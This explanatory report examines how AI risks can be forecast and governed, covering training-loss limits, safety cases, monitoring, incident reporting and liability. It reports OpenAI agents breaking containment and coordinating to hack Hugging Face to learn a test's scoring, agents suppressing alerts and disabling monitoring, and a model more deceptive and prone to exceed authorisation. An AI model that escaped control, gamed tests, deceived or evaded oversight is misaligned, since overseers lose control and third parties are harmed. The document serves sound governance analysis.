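| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely four Anthropic models were to give a particular harmful answer. They then used smaller samples of requests to forecast the highest probability of that answer in larger sets. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried.

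That is accurate enough to help decide whether to investigate further, but some errors were very large. On a logarithmic scale, the average error across all settings was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries, so it erred on the safe side more often.

A second experiment is closer to the Hugging Face case because it tested what a model would choose to do. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that it would choose that option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when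 no instruction in the test sample had made the model favour the harmful option, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. But attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and customers find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues didn't test how accurate their forecasts remain after such changes. They also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses would require a factor of a million.

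The July runs would have violated this assumption even if OpenAI had used the method. An agent that finds messages from hundreds of others is no longer in the situation its developer tested, and the agents created the new situation. The forecaster also has to define a behaviour before measuring its probability, and nobody seems to have been looking for agents with separate tasks that worked together against another company.

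A developer can sometimes avoid running millions of trials by creating the rare situation on purpose, but someone has to think of the situation first. If a message board appears in one in a million runs but 90% of agents join once they find it, a test that supplies a fake board would probably reveal the problem within a few attempts. In this case, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

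## OpenAI's November 2026 proposal to set development limits by training loss

Nobody at OpenAI had thought to test for the behaviour its agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a safety rule that would not depend on anticipating such behaviour. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asks AI developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better.

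Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, as Stanciuc noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). He also doesn't say who would check the measurements, or what would happen to a developer that broke its promise.

### The published losses

OpenAI had not published these losses before. It measured them on code from its internal codebase that it had held out of training. The Japanese news report *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (日本時事新聞, 2026) lists every value on OpenAI's chart.

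| Date | Model | Loss | OpenAI's description, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | Converses fluently |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | Does better if it thinks before answering |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.902 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | |
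| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | A useful programmer |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | A cybersecurity expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | |

In the essay, Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics. He says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be.

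OpenAI may reach that range soon. Its models' training loss fell by 0.025 in the 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and by 0.127 in the next 11 months, about 15 times as fast. The internal model's loss is 0.032 above 0.70. At the average rate of those 11 months, OpenAI would reach 0.70 around February 2027 and 0.68 less than two months later.

Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and spending on computing power, and a smaller part to AI doing some of the research. AI's contribution may be growing. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI reported on 18 November that every pretraining idea its staff considered important for GPT-6 Astra came from people, but some researchers said that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had supplied an important insight for GPT-6.2 Astra.

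### From lower loss to a limit

Pachocki's argument has five steps.

1. Developers can measure loss on text that they kept out of training. It stays informative for longer than tests of particular skills, which models outgrow within a few years.
2. New capabilities come mainly from lower loss. Post-training and prompting then bring out what the model can already do in principle.
3. Nobody can tell beforehand which capabilities will appear at which loss. OpenAI may not even be testing for the next ones.
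4. As loss falls, the main method of monitoring models becomes less reliable.
5. Developers should therefore stop at an agreed loss until monitoring reaches a stated milestone.

The fourth step uses chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and look for signs of bad intentions. In his September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, partly because better pretraining lets models solve harder problems without writing anything out, which leaves monitors less to read. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He gives a successor to this method as an example of a suitable milestone.

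He wants an agreement soon because he fears a sudden acceleration. He thinks that as early as 2027, models could start solving problems in pretraining research as abruptly as they did in mathematics. Loss could then fall much faster than monitoring improves. Boaz Barak of OpenAI describes this as a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss and the resulting models are better at producing clever ideas.

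### Whether the argument works without a forecast

This proposal uses training loss to limit development. It requires predicting only that a model at a loss of 0.69 will probably be able to do important things that present models can't, not that it will be able to design a virus or shut down a power grid. Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, which Pachocki agrees with, therefore supports the proposal.

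The rule also relies on the quantity that developers predict best. A registered forecast from the open project Marin was within 1% of the final loss. At a loss of 0.70, a 1% error is 0.007, about a third of the width of Pachocki's range. A developer that could predict loss this accurately would usually know before a run whether the model would cross the limit, and could stop before producing weights that someone might steal.

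Choosing the number is harder. A limit of 0.70 permits every model with a higher loss, so anyone proposing it must assume that developers can build all of those models safely with their current monitoring. Nobody can be confident of that if nobody can tell which abilities appear at which loss. Pachocki extrapolated his range from recent progress and gives no probability for it. Not knowing what comes next is a good reason to set some limit, but it doesn't justify choosing 0.70 over 0.73, a loss OpenAI has already reached.

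Developers could choose the limit better by measuring how monitoring becomes less effective as loss falls. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI published research on 10 November showing that models get better at solving problems without written reasoning as their loss falls. OpenAI cautions that this is an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor. Still, developers could deliberately train some misbehaviour into models at several losses, record how often the monitors catch it, and set the limit before the catch rate becomes too low. They would then be forecasting the performance of a safeguard, which they can test repeatedly, rather than an unknown danger. Other companies and governments could also check the results.

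Allowing training to a lower loss would also require a forecast. Suppose a new monitoring method works on every model with a loss of 0.70 or higher. Developers would have to judge whether it will still work at 0.68, on models that nobody has trained yet and that may be better at recognising tests. They could lower the limit in small steps and test the method again at each one, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify how large a step should be.

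### How a loss limit would have worked since 2023

Pachocki acknowledges that loss does not account for advances outside pretraining. For example, GPT-4o and o1 share a published value of 0.904, although only o1 was a reasoning model. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 also share a value, yet GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5 on OpenAI's capture-the-flag hacking challenges. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used the same base model as GPT-5.1, as its name suggests, none of that improvement came from lower loss.

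If developers had agreed in March 2023 not to go below a training loss of 0.88, OpenAI could still have released o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The first model to break the limit would have been GPT-4.5, which disappointed people. The next would have been GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in hacking, so the limit would have stopped an important model. But in the almost three years before that, OpenAI could have greatly improved its models within the limit, as it did with o1, o3 and GPT-5. Also, nobody in 2023 had a particular reason to choose 0.88.

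The losses at which hacking ability appeared are hard to identify even in hindsight. GPT-5.5, at a loss of 0.848, was already well above the trend measured by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's chart labels GPT-5.6 Sol, at 0.828, a "cybersecurity expert", while the essay places transformative hacking ability below 0.8. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra, at 0.783, as "Critical". These are different levels of ability, and hacking seems to have improved across the whole range from 0.87 to 0.78. A range as narrow as 0.68 to 0.70 therefore looks more precise than the evidence allows.

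Mowshowitz questions whether lower loss caused the jump in mathematics. He accepts that they happened together, but nearly everything about AI models improves over time, so any two measures of progress will tend to move together. The mathematical results also depended on inference compute. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and said it had used about 10,000 agents. A single agent running the same model might have failed. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, has not confirmed the result because it won't consider a solution until at least two years after publication.

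Other developers' models could help show whether loss tracks mathematical ability. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, and that Google has announced proofs too. If Anthropic's and Google's base models also have a loss of about 0.76 on OpenAI's code, the link would look much stronger. If one of them has a loss of 0.85, a limit based on OpenAI's experience would be too low to catch other developers' models with the same ability.

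GPT-4.5 is the clearest exception to the idea that lower loss brings new capabilities. For the next year it had the lowest loss of any OpenAI model, but it was not the most capable. Pachocki could reply that its abilities were latent and that OpenAI had not trained it to reason the way it trained o3. This is plausible, but it means that two models with the same loss can differ enormously in what they do, which weakens the case for relying on loss alone. Pachocki also proposes limits based on "other measurements" but doesn't name any. The limits would have to depend heavily on a measurement that covered reasoning and tool use.

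### Comparing one developer's loss with another's

A common limit requires a number that means the same thing at every company, and loss per token doesn't when their tokenisers differ. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, propose a way to correct for this. Microsoft suggests reporting bits per byte, which spreads the total error over the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

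$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L \times T}{B \ln 2}$$

Here $L$ is the loss per token, $T$ is the number of tokens in the text and $B$ is its length in bytes. If one developer's tokens average 4 bytes and its model has a loss of 0.80, the result is 0.29. A rival whose tokens average 3 bytes gets the same result with a loss of 0.60. If the limit were a loss per token of 0.70, only the rival's model would seem to have crossed it, although both models predict the text equally well.

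Microsoft appears to be the only other developer that has published a comparable loss. With OpenAI's permission, it tested MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's held-out code and got 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.828. The two companies use the same tokeniser, so the losses can be compared directly. But Microsoft calls its access to that code a special case. Other companies would need a shared dataset, and once many people have copies of it, some of the text may end up in training data. A model that has memorised the test would then appear to have crossed the limit.

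OpenAI's choice to measure loss on code creates another problem. Pachocki leaves GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because, he says, their training data makes code a poor test of them. A model trained mainly on biology papers could similarly have a high loss on code and still have dangerous knowledge of biology. A limit would probably have to cover several kinds of text, and whoever sets it would have to decide whether a model crosses it when one loss falls too low or when the average does.

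Developers now try to get the lowest loss they can, but a limit would also give those that wanted to keep going a reason to make their base models look worse. A developer might, for instance, leave some code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage, after recording the official loss. Pachocki notes that algorithmic progress can blur the line between training stages, so an agreement would have to define exactly when developers take the measurement. An auditor with access to the training records could catch the most obvious tricks.

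Even the losses on OpenAI's own curve may not be fully comparable over time because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, OpenAI changed its tokeniser. If the new tokeniser, introduced with GPT-4o, split the code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 on the old scale, and the loss would have fallen substantially during the apparently flat period after GPT-4. That could explain some of the similarity between the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It wouldn't explain why the loss fell only from 0.904 to 0.888 in the 19 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's models improved greatly.

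The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. This could happen if recent training data resembled the held-out code more closely than earlier training data did. Microsoft's result counts slightly against this explanation, since a second company's model did about as well as OpenAI's model from July. Testing on a second dataset would be a better check, and OpenAI could do that without revealing anything about its methods.

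### The unknown floor

Pachocki also concedes that the floor is unknown, which makes it hard to say how far away a limit is. The table shows the step from the internal model's 0.732 to a limit of 0.70 under two invented floors. The last column is only a rough illustration because it uses the exponent of 0.15 from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit to different text.

| Floor | Reducible loss at 0.732 | Reducible loss at 0.70 | Reduction | Extra compute needed |
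|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.232 | 0.200 | 14% | About 3 times |
| 0.65 | 0.082 | 0.050 | 39% | About 27 times |

With the lower floor, a developer could reach a loss of 0.70 with one ordinary training run. With the higher floor, reaching it would take a much larger advance, and the resulting model might be far more capable than the small fall in loss suggests. Equal reductions in loss would therefore not bring equal increases in risk, and a series of limits at 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66, for example, could allow a larger increase in risk each time. Developers could reduce this problem by making each step smaller than the last.

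### Responses up to early December

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal on the day it appeared. Researchers who follow AI progress mostly welcomed the data. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus, wasn't sure it was the right metric for slowing development but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A better algorithm can lower a model's loss below a limit while its training compute stays under a threshold.

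Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published comparable training losses by early December. Nathan Calvin, who has no inside information, suspects that Anthropic's are in the unredacted version of METR's report on the company. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should release them but sees a legal obstacle. The company had just sold shares to the public, and until 14 December it was in a quiet period, when American securities law makes new disclosures risky. Anthropic also wrote in its share prospectus that its chief executive's call for slower progress "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

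That chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November. It proposes legislation built on five principles, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the law would make it possible to block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Amodei also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model can help improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

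Amodei's plan would limit development by what tests show a model can do, while Pachocki's would limit it by training loss. Amodei's limit would cover gains from post-training that leave the loss unchanged, but not an ability that nobody had tested for, which is the case Pachocki worries about most. Pachocki's limit could apply before the model exists, but a developer could stay within it and still build something much more dangerous.

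No government appears to have adopted a limit based on loss. Altman linked the idea to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six technology companies agreed in September to develop safety standards. Microsoft, the only company that responded to OpenAI with its own figure, is not one of the six. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable.

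A law may have better prospects after January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, as Stanton explains in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). But Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Some legislators want to go much further than either company. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

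## Which governance tools need a forecast and which work without one

A limit on training loss means developers don't have to predict particular abilities, but someone still has to judge that every model within the limit is safe enough to build. Most governance tools depend on a judgement like this, but some need a much more specific one. A developer that schedules its tests by compute has to know how quickly an ability can go from barely detectable to dangerous, while a hospital that buys backup generators only has to know that someone may attack the power grid.

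| Tool | What someone must predict | How far ahead | How precisely | If the prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | That models below the line are safe enough | Years, until lawmakers revise it | Well enough to place the line | A dangerous smaller model escapes the duties |
| Scheduled tests | How fast an ability can become dangerous | One testing interval | To within the safety buffer | The warning comes too late |
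| Safety case before training | What the model will be able to do, or whether containment will hold | One run, or part of one | Closely for ability, roughly for containment | The developer trains a model it can't control |
| Agreed loss limit | The next model's loss, and that models within the limit are safe | One run for loss, longer for safety | About 1% for loss | Developers build a dangerous model within the limit |
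| Security for all frontier models | How capable thieves and escaping models could be | As long as the security takes to build | An upper bound | Someone steals the weights, or a model gets out |
| Staged release | That early failures will be small and visible | Weeks or months | Roughly | Harm spreads before the developer can withdraw the model |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing, but they must choose what to examine | – | – | They overlook an ability |
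| Monitoring in use | That monitors will still work on the next model | One model | Roughly | Misuse goes unseen |
| Incident reporting | Which kinds of event will matter | Years, until lawmakers revise the list | By category | Serious events go unreported |
| Whistleblower protection | Which staff will learn of a danger | Years | By job | The person who knows stays silent |
| Liability | What kind of harm could follow | Until the harm occurs | By general type | The company pays afterwards, if it can |
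| Societal resilience | Which parts of society are exposed | Years | By general type | Money goes to the wrong defences |

### Where the forecast carries the weight

The tools in the top four rows depend on a forecast of what models will do, and such forecasts have a mixed record. Developers can predict training loss well, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and a loss limit can rely on those predictions. But the limit is useful only if models with lower loss are more dangerous, and GPT-4.5 had a record low loss without being the most capable model.

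Compute thresholds assume something similar about compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 and was still the stronger model.

Scheduled tests need only a short-range forecast, but even that can be difficult, since GPT-3's addition scores rose tenfold between one model and the next. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a scoring rule that gives partial credit can show an ability developing earlier, but this helps only if someone has already chosen the right task. Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety buffer because it couldn't confidently predict how large the buffer needed to be.

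At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a condition for agreed capability limits. OpenAI and its rivals would have to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a limit. The criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

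### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries used such arguments before AI developers did (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer can argue that a current model is unable to cause serious harm, but for a more dangerous model, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards will hold.

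An argument that a model is safe because it can't do a harmful thing is fairly easy to check once the model exists, because testers can try to make it do that thing. Before training, the same argument is a capability forecast. Bhagia and colleagues forecast benchmark scores on exam questions for two models trained in much the same way, and their errors ranged from 0.3 to 11 points. A developer that promised its next model would be unable to attack a power grid would have even less evidence for its forecast.

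An argument from safeguards requires less forecasting. The developer has to show that its containment and monitoring would hold against the strongest model the run could plausibly produce, whatever that model is good at. The developer can also shorten the forecast by renewing the argument during the run. If engineers test every week whether the latest checkpoint can break out of its test environment, they only have to predict how much stronger the model could become in a week.

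OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, follows this approach. OpenAI wants developers to have structured safety documentation before "continuing" any frontier reinforcement learning run, so the duty continues after the run begins. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

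The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks. They would also track how often models recognise a test, and would have to stop training if the rate reached a set level. They would use checkpoints from the training run to attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments where models work), and store records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them.

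Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

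A document of this kind might have helped in July, when one OpenAI team relied on the agents being isolated although another had already seen them communicate. Someone who had to write down each assumption and find evidence for it would have had a good reason to ask other teams. But the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company, and it isn't clear that they would apply to a test like ExploitGym. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, goes further and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

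All the reviewers work for the company whose run they would be delaying. In aviation and nuclear power, an outside regulator reads the argument. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could perhaps take on part of the outside regulator's role. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company fully carried them out, but he doesn't know whether they would be enough.

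The method is also new. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute warned readers not to expect that year's sketches of safety cases to inspire high confidence, and said that most of the important details would depend on scientific debate about experiments. The risk is that a company produces a well-organized document whose central claim nobody can test.

### How much warning a safeguard needs

When a safeguard takes time to build, a planner can work out how early to start. If an ability doubles every $d$ months and the safeguard takes $s$ months, work has to begin when the ability has reached the fraction

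$$f = 2^{-s/d}$$

of the dangerous level. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that models' time horizon on hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a safeguard that takes six months has to be under way at $2^{-6/4.7}$, or about 41% of the dangerous level. With the eight-month doubling time that the institute had estimated three months earlier, it could wait until about 59%.

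| Time to build the safeguard | Start at, if ability doubles every 4.7 months | Start at, if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 86% | 92% |
| 6 months | 41% | 59% |
| 12 months | 17% | 35% |
| 24 months | 3% | 13% |

Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 16 hours. With the faster doubling, work on a safeguard that takes six months should start when the horizon is 6.6 hours. Work on one that takes two years should start when the horizon is about 28 minutes, and at that point few people would believe there was a problem.

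Both inputs to this calculation can be wrong. A planner who trusted the eight-month estimate would start work on the safeguard when models reached 59% of the dangerous level. If the true doubling time was 4.7 months, models would become dangerous three and a half months later, with the safeguard still two and a half months from completion. An error in the dangerous level can take away even more time. If models become dangerous at half the level the planner assumed, the planner loses one full doubling time, and a planner who started at 41% has about 1.3 months left instead of six.

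The formula also assumes steady growth. If the best model is at 35% of the dangerous level, a planner using the 41% rule hasn't started. If the next model is three times as capable, it arrives at 105%, and the safeguard will be six months late. To allow for a sudden jump by a factor of $J$, the planner has to divide the starting point by $J$:

$$f = \frac{2^{-s/d}}{J}$$

By Epoch AI's measure, Mythos Preview arrived about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. To get six months' notice of a model that may come that early, a planner has to allow 13 months. That means starting work on the safeguard when models reach 15% of the dangerous level with the faster doubling, or 32% with the slower one. These figures are rough, because Epoch AI used a different scale from the institute's time horizon. To get six months' notice despite a tenfold jump like the one in GPT-3's addition scores, the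 planner would have to start at 4% with the faster doubling. A developer with a trigger that low would be building the safeguard for practically every frontier model and could skip the measurement.

### Security for every frontier model, and staged release

OpenAI moved towards that policy in August 2026. Because Astra might have critical hacking ability, OpenAI applied its strictest security to all work involving the model and to other hacking-related work. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

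This kind of precaution doesn't depend on knowing which ability comes next, but it does need an upper bound on a model's abilities, since containment that today's best model can't break may not hold the one in training. The RAND report quoted by Anthropic concluded that no company can yet build adequate security against the most capable state attackers.

Staged release means giving a model to a few users first and widening access as evidence comes in. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends it because it gives everyone else more time to prepare. Staged release also exposes failures that tests miss. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI's staff saw new kinds of failure that none of its earlier evaluations had caught. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole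 sequence of actions, and then restored limited access (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

Suppose a model does something harmful in one session out of 10,000. If 100 trusted users each run 50 sessions a week, the chance of seeing the problem within four weeks is about 86%, with about two harmful sessions expected in that time. A general release with 10 million sessions a week would produce about 1,000 harmful sessions in the first week. Releasing to a small group first doesn't require anyone to predict the failure, but it works only if each failure is small, visible and reversible.

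Sometimes the early stages stop a release altogether. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra on the basis of internal tests, without a forecast. Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. But the Hugging Face breach happened before any release, so a company that relies on stages has to treat its own laboratory as the first stage.

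### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work within a company, with access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. They shorten the delay between a model gaining an ability and someone outside the company learning about it.

Anthropic staff had been using one unreleased model for at least three months when METR published its review in November. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, an ability grows by a factor of about 1.56 in three months. A government that wanted six months' notice might plan to act when public models reached 41% of the dangerous level. But the best private model would then be at 64%, leaving only three months. An evaluator inside the company could detect the ability three months earlier, without a forecast.

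METR's two visits in 2026 show that the value of a visit depends heavily on its terms. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and OpenAI chose the period under investigation. These arrangements are still far better than what governments had in 2024. Bernardi and colleagues noted that year that the UK's institute had not received frontier models before their release. One reported reason was that developers found it hard to coordinate with institutes in several countries.

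Evaluators embedded in a company do little for the public if they can't report what they find. They would be much more useful if they could choose what to examine, tell a regulator about an urgent danger without the company's permission, and stay long enough to follow a model from early training to release. An evaluator at OpenAI in May could have learned about the agents' message board, but only by talking to the team that had noticed it.

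Evaluators who look at the whole company are also less likely to miss improvements that come from outside the base model. Goemans and colleagues call this broader approach entity governance, because the duties fall on the organisation rather than each model. They warn that it can turn into form-filling and has little effect on models whose weights anyone can download, and that licensing can protect established companies from competition.

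### Monitoring and reporting

After the breach, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its models' tool use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that a likely serious violation is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Together, these limits add up to an hour, much less than the roughly two and a half days that the attack on Hugging Face lasted.

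An alert is useful only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the hacking tests continue after an alert in June. The monitors must also keep working as models improve. OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off, according to California's complaint (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). So monitoring removes the need to forecast dangerous abilities, but it requires a forecast that the monitor will still work. That forecast is easier to test but not certain.

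Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers monitor public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques, and retest old models when one appears. They also consider having cloud companies look for unusual patterns of use, but expect serious legal, technical and commercial obstacles.

Reporting rules require developers to tell governments about such discoveries. Under SB 53, developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Deadlines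 under the Code of Practice range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

These rules work without a forecast of which model will cause an incident, but lawmakers have to decide beforehand what counts as one. Most of SB 53's categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so it seems to fit only the category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and that category has further conditions. The breach fits more easily under the EU's list, which includes cyberattacks.

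The deadlines also start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack, and a five-day deadline would have started only then. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day, so the reporting rule would have added little. Better monitoring could have saved more than a week.

Companies may also define their own coverage narrowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU rules, applies to models the company has released, and to internal models only in some cases that involve getting around oversight. Most of the agents in the breach ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

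Whistleblower protection covers some of these gaps, since an employee can report a danger that fits no category. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A researcher on another team who found the danger would have to rely on more general laws. The people who spoke anonymously to Axios in November seem to know things that haven't come out through official channels, but a regulator can do little with their information because it can't question them.

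### California's suit against OpenAI

Liability gives a company that expects to pay for harm a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. Whether it expects to pay may depend on which harms a court considers foreseeable.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had described the events behind the attack as unexpected.

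Both descriptions could be accurate, because they concern different predictions. Nobody seems to have foreseen that about 700 agents would attack a particular company to learn how a test was scored. It is much easier to predict that an agent with expert hacking skills might break out of weak containment when given an impossible task. Bonta also relies on earlier, smaller failures. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him calling the attack one of "80 known incidents". That number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Each earlier escape makes it harder to call the next one a surprise, even though these weren't 80 confirmed attacks.

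The state makes two claims, set out in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One is that OpenAI broke unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The other is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it affects a community or a large number of people. The state wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

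If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but the orders and the loss of profits are probably the serious threats. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court had ruled on the claims when these reports appeared.

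If the state wins, developers will have to guard against general kinds of harm they can foresee, even when they can't predict the details. That would fit what forecasters can do. But a standard based on foreseeability can discourage forecasting. A company that writes down a 5% chance of a breach has created evidence against itself, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody make the estimate. Courts can reduce this problem by asking what a careful developer should have known, and lawmakers could remove it by making developers pay for certain harms whether or not they were foreseeable.

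Liability works worst for the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is $500 million, a twentieth of that. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but insurers would then need a forecast, which nobody has.

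### Preparing society

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to damage into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy acts on the development and spread of capabilities. They want more work on the later stages. They call this work adaptation and divide it into three forms.

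- **Avoidance** makes harmful use harder or less attractive. For attacks on critical infrastructure, this could mean international agreements to track down and prosecute attackers, and better detection of intruders.
- **Defence** accepts that someone will try and makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software, and share information about attacks.
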